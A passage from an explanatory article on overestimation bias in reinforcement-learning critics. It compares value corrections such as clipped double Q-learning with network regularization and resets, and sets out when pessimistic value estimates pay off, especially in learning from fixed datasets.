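- network regularization: layer normalization, spectral normalization (which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input) or weight decay;
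- methods that keep the network able to learn: periodic resets, a different activation function or a different optimizer.

They ran each version with ten seeds on seven DeepMind Control tasks and seven robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, at both 2 and 16 updates per step.

Network regularization and resets generally helped more than correcting the value estimates. In agents that already used them, adding a correction often lowered performance. TOP was the exception and worked well on DeepMind Control, while GPL gave the least reliable results on both DeepMind Control and Meta-World. Clipped double Q-learning helped with locomotion on DeepMind Control but clearly hurt on Meta-World. Even among locomotion tasks its effect varied, and other techniques could make up for the harm it did on a running quadruped but not on a hopping robot. On the simulated dogs, the choice of correction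 hardly mattered once the agent had layer normalization and resets.

Overestimation may still be harmful. Of the measures Nauman and colleagues tracked, it correlated most strongly with low returns on both benchmarks, except on the dog tasks, where large critic gradients were a better predictor. Spectral normalization, like layer normalization, reduced overestimation more than the corrections designed for that purpose. A normalized critic may leave less overestimation to correct, but taking the minimum of two estimates still lowers the target wherever they differ. The correlation between overestimation and low returns could have other explanations, however, since unstable training can cause both.

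The study used only SAC, mostly with direct measurements of the robot's position and speed. Results differed in a small test with images, which used three seeds. Layer normalization lowered the score from 173 to 88 on a swinging pendulum task and from 727 to 680 on a running task, but raised it from 75 to 116 on a hopping task. Layer normalization was the best regularizer on DeepMind Control, while spectral normalization was best on Meta-World.

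### Minimum, mean or neither in recent methods

Algorithms from 2025 and 2026 differ in how many critics they use. REPPO and STAC each have a single critic, while MRS.Q takes the lowest of ten estimates and did much worse on some tasks when it used only two. MRS.Q plans ahead, and a planner searches for high estimates more thoroughly than an actor does, which may explain why so much pessimism helped.

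SimbaV2, by Lee and colleagues, focuses on normalizing the network. It also scales rewards with running statistics to keep the size of the actor's and critic's losses steady.

CWAC instead adds further pessimism to the minimum of two critics, but its networks follow the standard SAC design, and its baselines did not include heavily normalized methods such as SimbaV2. Its gains over SAC and TD3 show that more pessimism can help an ordinary critic. They don't conflict with the finding of Nauman and colleagues, which concerns critics with regularized networks.

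### When pessimism pays

The strongest argument for pessimism applies when the agent can't correct its mistakes. Let L(a) be a lower bound on the true value of each action, and let the agent choose the action with the highest bound. Then

μ(chosen) ≥ L(chosen) ≥ L(best).

The loss is therefore at most μ(best) − L(best), the amount by which the agent undervalues the best action, however little it knows about the others. Under optimism, the possible loss depends instead on how much the agent overrates the action it chooses. New data reduce that error, but without them the agent can keep choosing the same overrated action.

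The case for pessimism is clearest when an agent learns from a fixed dataset. Suppose the data contain 100 trials of one action, with an average reward of 0.5, and a single trial of each of 50 others. If every reward is 0 or 1 and the other actions earn a 1 only 20% of the time, about ten of them will have an average of 1. An agent that picks the action with the highest average will choose one of these, expecting 1 but getting 0.2 on average. If it first subtracts a large enough penalty for small samples, it will choose the well-tested action instead.

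*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) uses a similar example, in which the dataset contains more trials of some actions than others. In its deep-learning experiments, on four small Atari-style games, the algorithm penalizes a policy for departing from the one that collected the data. Because the data-collecting policy is unknown, the algorithm first trains a network to imitate the recorded actions.

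An agent that collects its own data can be in a similar position for a while. With 20 updates per environment step, the critics change many times before new experience can correct them. On a real robot, one bad trial may also cause damage that later improvement can't make up for. In the example with actions A and B, trying A is worthwhile because the agent loses little by trying it and can use what it learns many times. If the agent had only one choice left, exploring would have no value, and it should pick the action with the higher expected reward. An agent with a β of 1 would still choose B, although A's average estimate is twice as high. Pessimism is justified there only if the average is likely to be inflated or if a bad outcome does more harm than the reward reflects.

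Both inequalities require valid bounds, which critics trained on the same data don't guarantee. No choice of β corrects an error that all the critics share; the agent needs new data or a different network to correct it.
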